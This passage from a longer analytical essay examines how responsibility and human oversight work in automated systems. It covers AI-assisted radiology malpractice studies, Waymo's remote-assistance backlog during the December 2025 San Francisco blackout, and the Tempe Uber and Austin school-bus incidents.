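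A second experiment, published in Nature Health in March 2026, tested whether a radiologist can protect herself by reading the images twice. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who overruled a correct AI alert and missed a brain bleed. In one version, she read the images once, after the AI had flagged them. In the other, she also read them before seeing the AI's result. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, 74.7 percent sided with the patient in the first version and 52.9 percent in the second. The figure without any AI was 56.3 percent.

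Reading the scan first without AI may also protect against wrong advice, because the radiologist forms an opinion before she sees the AI's suggestion. But this takes time, which the hospital may have bought the software to save. It also does not work with a triage tool, because the tool's flag is visible before she opens the scan.

Participants in both experiments judged written cases without expert testimony or discussion with other jurors, so the percentages are not forecasts of verdicts. Each case also involved only one AI tool and a radiologist who had looked at the images. A patient with a subarachnoid bleed might instead be harmed by a delay because two triage tools, both working as their suppliers promised, moved other people ahead in the queue. If the radiologist read the scan correctly as soon as it reached her, the patient's strongest claim might be against the hospital, which chose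 the tools and the rule for ranking their alerts. Neither experiment asked participants about this kind of delay.

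## Robotaxis that all asked for help at once: San Francisco, December 2025

Long waits for human attention can cause harm on the street as well as in a hospital. On December 20, 2025, a power outage shut off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis sent questions to the company's remote staff faster than the staff could answer. Some cars stood at intersections waiting for a reply, and one disabled car held up an ambulance.

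Responsibility is less divided here than in a hospital with four suppliers. Waymo develops the driving software, decides when it should send a person a request for help, and sets the number of people on duty. The problem came from one event that affected hundreds of Waymo's cars at once.

### What happens when a car asks a question

In remote assistance, off-site staff answer questions that self-driving vehicles send when their software has low confidence about how to proceed. Waymo calls these staff "agents", but this section calls them "assistants" to avoid confusion with AI agents.

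Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with unusually arranged cones, where the driving software may send an assistant a question about which lane the cones are meant to close. Ryan McNamara (2026), Waymo's head of operations, wrote in a letter to US Senator Edward Markey that the software also requests help as an extra check in some situations where it could confidently proceed.

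Waymo's system sends each question to an available assistant who has passed a test for that type of request. The easiest requests are to check whether a car is clean or occupied, and the hardest involve finding a way around an obstacle. The assistant sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the recordings. She can answer the question, tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path, but she cannot steer, brake or accelerate.

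The software compares her answer with what the sensors currently show and may delay acting on it or reject it. In one of Waymo's demonstration videos, the car waits before taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. This check can fail, as it did when a Waymo followed an assistant's incorrect information and illegally passed a school bus.

McNamara writes that the average request takes seconds and that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. After handling a request, the assistant returns to a general pool and takes the next one, which comes from a different car.

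Drone operators in Cummings and Mitchell's experiments sometimes forgot a vehicle they were supposed to be watching. Waymo's assistants can't make that mistake because they don't watch any vehicles, but they also have no way to notice a car that is in trouble and has not asked for help. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specializes in autonomous vehicles, considers this a basic weakness. In a New York Times article that appeared in The Star as *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), he said the cars often do not recognize that they are in trouble.

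### Who may move a stopped car

An ordinary assistant can suggest a path to a stopped car, but the car can reject it. The Event Response Team, made up of Waymo's most experienced assistants, handles collisions, towing and contact with the police. The team also has a tool that can prompt a car stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road to move forward at 2 miles per hour until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used this tool outside training.

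If the car still won't move, Waymo sends roadside staff to drive it away or a truck to tow it. Police and firefighters can move it sooner. San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals, then speak to Waymo through the car's external microphone. If Waymo's representative cannot reposition the car remotely, the company may release control so a firefighter can drive it.

The handover can be fairly fast when Waymo answers quickly. During the response to a shooting in Austin in March 2026, a police officer got into a stopped Waymo after about 30 seconds. He then spent nearly a minute talking to Waymo while he switched off the automated driving and moved the car into a garage. Waymo said the whole episode took less than three minutes, as reported in Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

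### About 43 cars for each assistant

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of February 17, about 70 assistants, including the Event Response Team, were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one assistant for about 43 cars. Roughly half the assistants worked in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest worked in two cities in the Philippines.

The average is only a rough guide, since some cars are parked or charging and assistants can answer only the types of request they have qualified for. It is far higher than any number the drone researchers found workable because these assistants do not monitor the cars between requests.

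*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the fleet had grown to 4,000 vehicles by October 2026 and that Waymo plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. At the February ratio of assistants to vehicles, Waymo would need about 467 assistants on duty for a fleet of that size. McNamara expects to need proportionally fewer because software improvements have materially reduced requests per mile.

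### The afternoon and evening of December 20

A fire at a substation owned by PG&E, the local electricity company, cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The times below come from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions on January 30. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) followed two weeks later, on behalf of the city's transport, police, fire and emergency departments.

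| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Some traffic lights are out. Waymo's cars have no notable difficulty with them. |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic. |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo begins returning cars to its depot because its own facilities are losing power. |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for help rise well above normal, and answers slow down. |
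| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call Waymo about a disabled car blocking an ambulance. The ambulance arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls about a car that fully blocks a street near a fire. Ten minutes later, a dispatcher is still on hold. |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up efforts to park or recall cars. |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about self-driving cars. |

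Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases it also sends an assistant a request to confirm that the car can go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post Waymo published three days later.

Some cars stayed at their intersections while they waited. According to the letter to Markey, the software resolves most of its requests itself and stays in control of the driving, but according to the filing, cars requesting this kind of confirmation wait until an assistant responds. Both descriptions can be accurate if most requests do not stop the car and these did. In that case, an average over all requests reveals little about what happens when the response is late and the car is stopped in an intersection.

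City dispatchers had trouble getting through as well. Between about 3:00 and 8:00 p.m., they made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. The calls averaged five minutes, but one lasted 53. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

The dispatchers were already receiving about 40 percent more emergency calls than on an average day. Like the overloaded operator at Milford Haven, they had one more system to attend to during an emergency that had little to do with it.

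The 31 calls totaled 156 minutes over five hours, which would keep one person busy only about half the time. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026). If so, the cars' requests and the emergency calls drew on some of the same capacity. A few people assigned only to the hotline might have answered the city promptly even while the cars waited.

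### Where Waymo and the city differ

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help, though it doubts that every car needed the help. The count also includes stops caused by ordinary congestion. Only 829 Waymos operated in the affected area between noon and 11:00 p.m., so many must have stopped more than once. Several accounts misreported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

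After more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo later told KQED (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026) that its own staff or tow trucks had retrieved cars 62 times and that emergency workers had moved two cars. The city's records show at least four cases in which emergency workers moved a car, and the city thinks the true number is higher because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports.

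The city identified 42 incidents involving self-driving cars between 2:00 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo blocked public transport in seven of them, once for 41 minutes. Comparing the 42 incidents with the 1,593 stops would be misleading, because most stops did not prompt a complaint and one incident could involve several cars.

Waymo has data that could settle some of the disagreement. The city wants to know how long each stop lasted and where it happened, but Waymo treats this information as confidential. In early January, Waymo would not even give the number of stops, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company voluntarily disclosed the total three weeks later.

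Waymo's explanation also changed somewhat. Gaslamp's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* quotes a spokesperson who attributed the delays partly to the outage's effect on "local connectivity", whereas the blog post and the filing attribute them to the number of requests. Extra assistants would help if there were too many requests, but not if the cars could not reach them.

At the March hearing, Waymo's Sam Cooper took full responsibility for what he called communication gaps. City supervisors (members of San Francisco's legislature) asked how many additional staff the company had hired, and Cooper had no figures. His colleague Chinmay Jain said having assistants in the Philippines made no difference to the outage. This is plausible, since the extra transmission delay is about a tenth of a second, while some cars waited for minutes.

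### How a backlog grows

Waymo has not published how many requests it received or how long each took, so the following rates are invented. Suppose 70 assistants each need 30 seconds per request. Each assistant could handle 120 requests an hour, and together they could handle 8,400, or 2.8 for each of the 3,000 cars.

Now suppose that 12,000 requests arrive in an hour. The backlog grows by 3,600 an hour. After one hour, a new request has 3,600 others ahead of it, and its wait is:

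3,600 / 8,400 = 0.43 hours, or about 26 minutes

| Requests per hour | Backlog after one hour | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 6,720 | almost none | about 0.1 seconds |
| 9,000 | 600 | 4 minutes |
| 12,000 | 3,600 | 26 minutes |
| 16,800 | 8,400 | 60 minutes |

The first row models requests that arrive at random and vary in length. At that rate, the assistants are busy 80 percent of the time, but fewer than one request in 20 has to wait. A manager looking at this record would see excellent service and no sign that about a third more requests would cause waits of several minutes.

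The backlog also outlasts the surge. If requests fell from 12,000 to 4,000 an hour after the first hour, the assistants would need another 49 minutes to catch up. Such a delay may partly explain why the city's reports peaked after Waymo had suspended its service.

These hypothetical assistants are probably too fast. At 30 seconds per request, 70 of them could have answered one request for each of the 7,000 dark signals in 50 minutes. That day, the real assistants may have taken much longer per request, or only some of them may have been qualified to handle these requests. Cars may also have asked repeatedly, or asked about the congestion as well as the lights. Without Waymo's figures, nobody outside the company can tell which of these factors mattered most, and each would call for a different remedy.

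### Why a shared pool fails when one event prompts every request

Sharing assistants among all the cars normally shortens the queue, as it does for drone operators. If Waymo instead gave each assistant her own 43 cars, a request would wait two minutes on average at the 80 percent load in the table. With the same number of assistants in a shared pool, the average wait is a tenth of a second.

The advantage depends on the cars having unrelated problems. If a car in Phoenix needs help with traffic cones, a car in Los Angeles is no more likely to meet a double-parked truck. The number of requests varies from minute to minute, but with thousands of cars the variation mostly cancels out. A power failure affects all the cars in an area at once, so their requests are correlated and the variation no longer cancels out.

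The 70 assistants would have cleared 140 requests a minute. If all 829 cars in the affected area had asked for confirmation in the same minute, the last car would have waited almost six minutes, even if no cars in other cities needed help. About 550 cars would still have been waiting after two minutes, the point at which California counts a stop as a "stoppage event".

Better software can make this worse in one respect, because Waymo needs fewer assistants on ordinary days if cars ask for help less often. McNamara writes that staffing will change with the request rate. If the company halved the number of assistants on duty, the last of the 829 cars would wait almost 12 minutes. To offset the smaller staff, the software would have to reduce requests during rare events as well as ordinary driving, which is hard to check before such an event occurs.

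Stopped cars also create more work for assistants by blocking traffic, which puts other cars in unusual situations and leads some of them to send their own requests. Sam Gebler, president of the city's firefighters' union, describes lines of Waymos in which the first cannot determine how to proceed and "the rest turn into paperweights" (KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026)). An assistant who spends 30 seconds answering the third car in such a line cannot get it moving, because the cars ahead are still stopped.

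### One decision in place of hundreds of answers

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment. They made sense for a small fleet, because in a small outage only a few cars would send requests and they would get quick answers. Waymo kept the requests as the fleet grew, and on December 20 they caused much of the delay. The company now says it is refining them to match its current scale.

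By the end of January, Waymo had made two changes to deal with correlated requests. An internal alert now sounds when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context, so they send fewer requests. In refinery terms, this is grouping, because a person makes one decision about the whole region instead of assistants making it separately for hundreds of cars.

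The alert could save a lot of time. Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes after the surge began, and the first lights had failed five hours before that. None of the assistants could make that decision, since each saw one car at a time. The alert shows the pattern to staff who can act on it.

Marking a region has the same weakness as a rule for suppressing alarms. If someone marks too large an area, or forgets to remove the mark when the power returns, many cars could skip a check they needed, whereas an assistant's mistake about one intersection affects only one car. The cars can still recognize a working signal with their own cameras, which limits the danger, and Waymo has not described any mistake in marking a region.

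Waymo also told the March hearing that it had trained its hotline staff further and created a way to handle the most urgent problems first. It would not commit to connecting the city's "avoid the area" messages directly to its software, a change the fire and emergency departments recommended. On December 20 the city sent two such messages about the fire near Grant Avenue, and a Waymo still blocked a unit on its way there.

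### What the critics want

Koopman called the blackout an "operational management failure" in handling many vehicles that needed help at once, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. This criticism is limited to operations. The software drove across thousands of dark signals, but the company's plan for the cars that stopped failed. Koopman also said an earthquake would have been a much more serious test.

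Missy Cummings, who ran many of the drone experiments described earlier and has advised the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and require backup capacity for catastrophic failures. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), she and Koopman both argued that companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size. The queue of help requests supports their argument. A city with ten robotaxis can tolerate a poor response to a blackout because firefighters could push the cars aside, but they could not move 800.

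Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, is more concerned with what a car does while it waits. The industry's standard scale distinguishes level 4 vehicles, which can reach a safe condition without human help, from level 3 vehicles, which rely on a person to take over when asked. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* argues that a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. Reclassifying the cars would not have cleared any intersections, but the test is useful because it is based on how a vehicle behaves when nobody answers its request for help.

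Aurora, a self-driving truck company, gives a clear answer to that test. If no one responds to a truck's request, the truck is supposed to make a safe maneuver such as leaving the freeway, according to *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Waymo's cars can also pull over if they lose their connection. On December 20, however, many cars were still connected but got no response. A car at the front of a line in a crowded intersection may have nowhere to pull over.

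Smith also suspects that companies have poor systems for sorting and reassigning requests when there are too many. He noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the outage. Staff may have to free one particular car before any of the others can move, and they cannot find that car if the system treats each request as a separate problem. They would need an interface with a map of the whole jam, not just the standard view from one car's cameras.

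Another approach is to limit the number of cars. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. This works well when requests rise gradually, but it would help less in a sudden blackout, because cars already in service would still have to get off the road.

### What the companies would not tell Senator Markey

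In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their vehicles use remote assistance. He also asked about staff, training and transmission delays. All seven companies refused to say how often their staff intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

The investigation found large differences between companies in practices that no federal standard covers. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, while most of the others say their staff can only give advice. Waymo was the only company with assistants abroad, and those assistants need a Philippine driver's license rather than an American one. Average one-way transmission delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds.

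Markey's office treats frequent interventions as evidence that the cars are less autonomous than the companies claim. McNamara replies that the raw number of requests is not material to how well the system drives, since many are extra checks that the software resolves itself. The objection is reasonable, because a cautious company that asks too often could look worse than a careless one that rarely asks. A low number may even be a bad sign, given Koopman's point about cars that fail to detect when they are in trouble.

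The number matters much more for judging whether a company has enough staff. As the table shows, a pool that works almost perfectly at 6,720 requests an hour fails badly at 12,000. An outsider who knows only that Waymo has 70 assistants and 3,000 cars cannot tell how close it is to its limit. Waymo says that disclosing its rates would reveal trade secrets to competitors. It could avoid this by giving the rates to regulators in confidence, as it already does with data on stoppages.

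### The fireworks of July 4, 2026

Waymos blocked streets in San Francisco again on July 4, 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to the waterfront for fireworks. Dozens of cars were stranded, and some ran out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Tow trucks could not reach them through the traffic. Some human drivers were stuck behind Waymos for more than three hours.

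The company had prepared for the event by sending an employee to the city's emergency operations center and agreeing to restrict where people could order a ride. But reports of stalled cars reached the center more than two hours before the show began.

Waymo gave a different cause this time. A spokesperson told the New York Times that "a number of factors" were responsible and that the cars had contributed to congestion, but did not mention a backlog of questions. The blackout fixes would therefore have helped little, since an assistant can tell a car that an intersection is clear but cannot recharge its battery or move the crowd in front of it.

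In both events, though, one disturbance affected many cars and also slowed down the people who were supposed to help. The blackout overloaded the remote assistants and cut power to Waymo's facilities, and the crowds on July 4 kept the tow trucks away. A company that plans its retrieval crews for ordinary breakdowns assumes that the crews will have open roads.

### Rules for remote assistance

A 2024 California law, AB 1777, gave robotaxi companies until July 1, 2026, to set up a hotline on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds. The longest call on December 20 lasted more than 50 minutes. The rule's main strength is that it is easy to check, but the person who answers may not be able to move the car.

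California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted broader regulations on April 28, 2026. They set licensing and training standards for remote staff and require companies to report immobilized vehicles, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local emergency officials may also order companies to direct their vehicles out of an area within two minutes of a message, according to a California Legislature analysis. On December 20, 2025, a dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the city's first message about the fire near Grant Avenue.

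A state senate bill, SB 1246, would add requirements for remote assistants and for technicians who go to stalled cars. Existing law does not require companies to send anyone, according to *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026). The bill was awaiting a vote in the State Assembly on August 19. The city had also asked the Public Utilities Commission to require emergency plans that grow with each company's fleet. The commission published a proposed decision on the first part of its new robotaxi rules on September 4.

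The federal government has moved more slowly. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, wrote to companies on July 8 that his agency had found "a clear pattern" of autonomous vehicles interfering with emergency workers. The agency has begun developing safety standards for driverless cars. A bill in Congress would require a national version of the emergency hotline and a minimum standard for how emergency workers can move a robotaxi.

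Most of these rules concern individual assistants or stopped cars. Better training would make each answer more reliable, but it would not keep 829 cars from asking for help at once. The DMV's new power to limit a company's fleet size comes closest to addressing this problem, and to what Cummings and Koopman proposed. Reports of immobilized vehicles will help the department decide when to limit a fleet, but only after cars have blocked streets. To act earlier, the department would need to know how many requests a company's assistants can handle and how many its cars could make on a bad day.

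## Who answers for an error that people and machines share: Tempe and Austin

In Austin, Texas, in January 2026, a remote assistant told a Waymo car that a school bus did not have its signals on, and the car drove past while children were boarding. Eight years earlier, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car killed a woman after its software failed to recognize her and the person behind the wheel did not look up. In each case, both the machine and a person had a chance to prevent the error, and other people had decided how the two would work together.

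Scholars have described three problems with assigning responsibility for such errors. There may be too many contributors to tell who was responsible, nobody may have had enough control to deserve blame, or the blame may fall on whoever was closest to the error.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected two common solutions. Blaming the person at the top ignores that she may not have known about a decision made five levels below her. Blaming the whole organization treats a clerk the same as the person who set the policy, and in practice it often means that nobody is held responsible.

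Thompson preferred to judge each person separately by asking whether she contributed to the outcome and whether she had a good excuse, such as ignorance she couldn't help or pressure she couldn't resist. Under this test, several people can be fully responsible for the same outcome, so adding a tenth contributor does not reduce the responsibility of the other nine.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She added three more obstacles to accountability: people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of programs while disclaiming liability for them. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of software errors, missing hardware safeguards and poor handling of early reports. Nissenbaum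 wanted clearer standards of care for programmers, and strict liability for defective consumer software, meaning that the maker pays whether or not it was careless.

Thompson's test has trouble when everyone acted reasonably and the harm came from the combination of their actions, because it excuses each person. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 2007 that an organization can be responsible in its own right, because it can decide how its members' work fits together. If only individuals could be held responsible, people could organize themselves so that nobody would answer for a harm they all foresaw.

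### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias made a more radical argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We can fairly blame a person for what a machine does only if she knew enough about its behavior and could control it. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer specifies the behavior and the operator follows the manual, so one of them is responsible. A machine that learns during use changes its own rules, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that in some cases nobody can justly be blamed.

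Deborah Johnson replied in 2015 that whether a responsibility gap opens depends on people's choices, not on the technology. We can hold people responsible for releasing a machine they couldn't predict, just as we hold a dog's owner responsible for letting it off the leash even though she couldn't predict the bite. Daniel Tigard went further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that our ordinary ways of holding people responsible are varied enough to handle such cases.

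This reply works well when the decision to take the risk was careless, but less well if the developers took every reasonable precaution and somebody died anyway. In that case they may still owe compensation, but they wouldn't deserve blame. The remaining responsibility gap is much smaller than the one Matthias described, and such a case looks a lot like an ordinary accident.

### The moral crumple zone

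A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology's reputation. The term covers cases in which people wrongly hold a person responsible for what a system did when that person had only limited control over it.

Elish's main historical case is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, and its other readings suggested there was too much water, so the operators shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a Los Angeles Times headline attributed the accident "primarily" to human error. An Associated Press story about the official findings mentioned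 the poor design of control rooms only at the end.

Elish objects that the coverage left out the engineers who designed the control room, the managers who had put up with a clogged pipe for weeks, and the regulators who paid little attention to how plants maintained their valves. She does not deny that the operators made the accident worse.

An experiment by Edmond Awad and colleagues, published in 2020, supports her. They asked people to judge hypothetical crashes of cars that a human and a machine drove together. When only one of the two made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that one, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

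The concept's weakness is that it depends on knowing how much control the operator had. If she could easily have prevented the accident and did not bother to, she deserves blame, even if others do too. The crash in Tempe shows how hard it is to establish whether an operator had that much control.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed her at 39 miles per hour. Uber employed a safety driver, who sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The times below come from the NTSB's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

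| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an emergency and holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up shortly afterward |
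| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

Each time the software changed Herzberg's classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew people did this, since its training for safety drivers included jaywalkers.

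Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it would slow gradually, even though harder braking would have softened the impact. Uber was relying on the safety driver to act during that second, but the car didn't signal to her that the delay had begun.

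The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, recreated the crash on a track with a dummy, an ordinary Volvo of the same model either missed the dummy or slowed down considerably.

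The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She told investigators she had been looking at Uber's tablet, but its data showed she had not been using it. While the car was moving, she spent about a third of her time looking down. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

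Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Even so, in the 11 months before March 2018 the company caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules.

### Who controlled what, and who was punished

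| | Controlled | Could have prevented the death by | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Steering and brakes, if she took over | Watching the road | Criminal conviction, three years' probation |
| Uber | The software, the delay, staffing and checks on drivers | Keeping Volvo's braking or a second person, or enforcing the phone rules | Settlement with relatives, suspension of testing in Arizona, no criminal charge |
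| Volvo | The original braking system and how Uber's software connected to it | Perhaps helping Uber to keep the braking on | None from the crash investigation |
| Arizona | Permission to test on its roads | Perhaps requiring a safety plan first | Criticism and recommendations from the NTSB |

In 2019, the prosecutor who reviewed the case against Uber found no basis for criminal liability. A grand jury charged the safety driver with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor safety management, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing as contributing factors. However, the agency does not assign blame, and the law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

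The responsibility gap explains very little of this. Nobody at Uber could have predicted the exact series of classifications, which is the kind of unpredictability Matthias had in mind. But Uber expected its software to make mistakes, which is why it had a safety driver. Ordinary design and staffing decisions turned a classification error into a death, and the people who made those decisions could foresee the risk at the time.

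"Many hands" is a better description. Investigators applying Thompson's test could have asked who approved the one-second delay, who accepted the loss of Volvo's braking without an equivalent replacement, and who decided that one person per car was enough. A prosecutor might still have struggled to prove that any one of these decisions was a crime, since each had a technical or business reason and relied on the driver to make up for it.

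The only person convicted was the human nearest the machine, which is the pattern Elish warned about. Yet the safety driver did have real control, at least for a few seconds, and she gave it up to watch television. The NTSB called her distraction both deliberate and "a typical effect of automation complacency". Both descriptions can be true. She was responsible for breaking the rule, and Uber was responsible for a setup that depended on nobody breaking it, even though it had already caught 18 drivers doing so. Her blame seems to me deserved but only a partial explanation of the death, and nobody at Uber was convicted for the company's part in it.

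### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past, and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove on with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

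The NTSB has not said what the assistant could see, how long she looked or why the car sent the question. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, wrote that the passing cars had prompted the question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. As of early December 2026, the NTSB had published only a preliminary account. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

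Only two days after the preliminary account came out, the trade magazine *School Bus Fleet* ran the headline "NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing" (2026). The NTSB had made no such determination, and the headline closely resembles the ones Elish collected from 1979. The assistant has fared better under the law than in the headline. She was not driving, and the school district sends its tickets for such violations to Waymo, which owns the cars.

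Waymo had already recalled its software for a different fault involving school buses. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that a software release in August 2025 had changed how its cars predicted what others would do. Some cars stopped for a school bus, concluded that they were in its way and drove on to clear the path. Waymo finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on November 17, but that update could not have corrected the wrong answer an assistant gave two months later.

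On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents it had identified happened after November 17. It has not said how many of them involved remote staff. Waymo says it has improved its cars' behavior and received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes a summer holiday, and somebody has to record a violation before a citation can be issued. Austin's buses carry cameras for this purpose, while reports from Atlanta depend on witnesses, as Koopman points out.

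### Can a car reject bad advice?

Waymo says its software checks advice from remote staff and can reject it. That assurance is most convincing when the car's own sensors can detect the danger.

The question in Austin was different because it required the assistant to interpret what the sensors were showing. The software's check on her answer failed in either of two possible cases. If the software was unsure about the signals, it had little to check her answer against. If it had recognized them correctly and needed only confirmation, it should have rejected her "No" but did not.

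One failure does not show how often the check works. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how often assistants give wrong answers and how many of those the cars reject, counted separately for each type of question. Suppose assistants answer 1,000 questions about school buses in a year and get ten wrong. One car would pass a bus illegally if the cars rejected nine of those answers, and ten would if they rejected none. An average over all questions could hide a weak check on school buses, since cars may be good at rejecting an instruction to take a blocked path and poor at rejecting a mistake about flashing lights.

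Waymo could keep the car stopped after a single "Yes" but let it act on a "No" only if a second assistant agreed or the cameras detected no lights and no stop arm for several seconds. Some cars would wait unnecessarily. Waiting cars were the problem during the San Francisco blackout, but another half minute behind a school bus does little harm.

The assurance also affects who should answer for the mistake. If the car makes the final decision, Waymo has to design for wrong answers from assistants, just as it must for dirty cameras. It cannot reassure regulators that the car decides for itself and then treat the assistant's error as the whole explanation. Waymo has not publicly done this, and the NTSB may yet find that the assistant's training, her screen or the wording of the question played a part.

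### Naming an owner for each connection

After an accident, everyone involved has a reason to describe their own part narrowly. Organizations can avoid some of this by deciding beforehand who is responsible for what, especially where one system depends on another. In Tempe, one such dependency was between Volvo's brakes and Uber's software. After the crash, Uber and Volvo moved Uber's radars to another frequency and agreed which braking command would take priority. Uber was back on the road with both systems active nine months after Herzberg's death.

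In the warehouse, the employer could list the connections that carry signals and put a name beside each.

| Connection | Owner | What the owner has to settle and test |
|---|---|---|
| Camera system to carts | Safety manager | How sure the cameras must be before carts slow down |
| Battery detector to carts | Maintenance manager | Whether carts stay away from an overheating rack |
| Delivery agent to carts | Dispatch manager | Whether a rebooking can send carts into a closed aisle |

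The safety manager would then have had to test the threshold that let a cart hit the kneeling worker, a job nobody had in the example.

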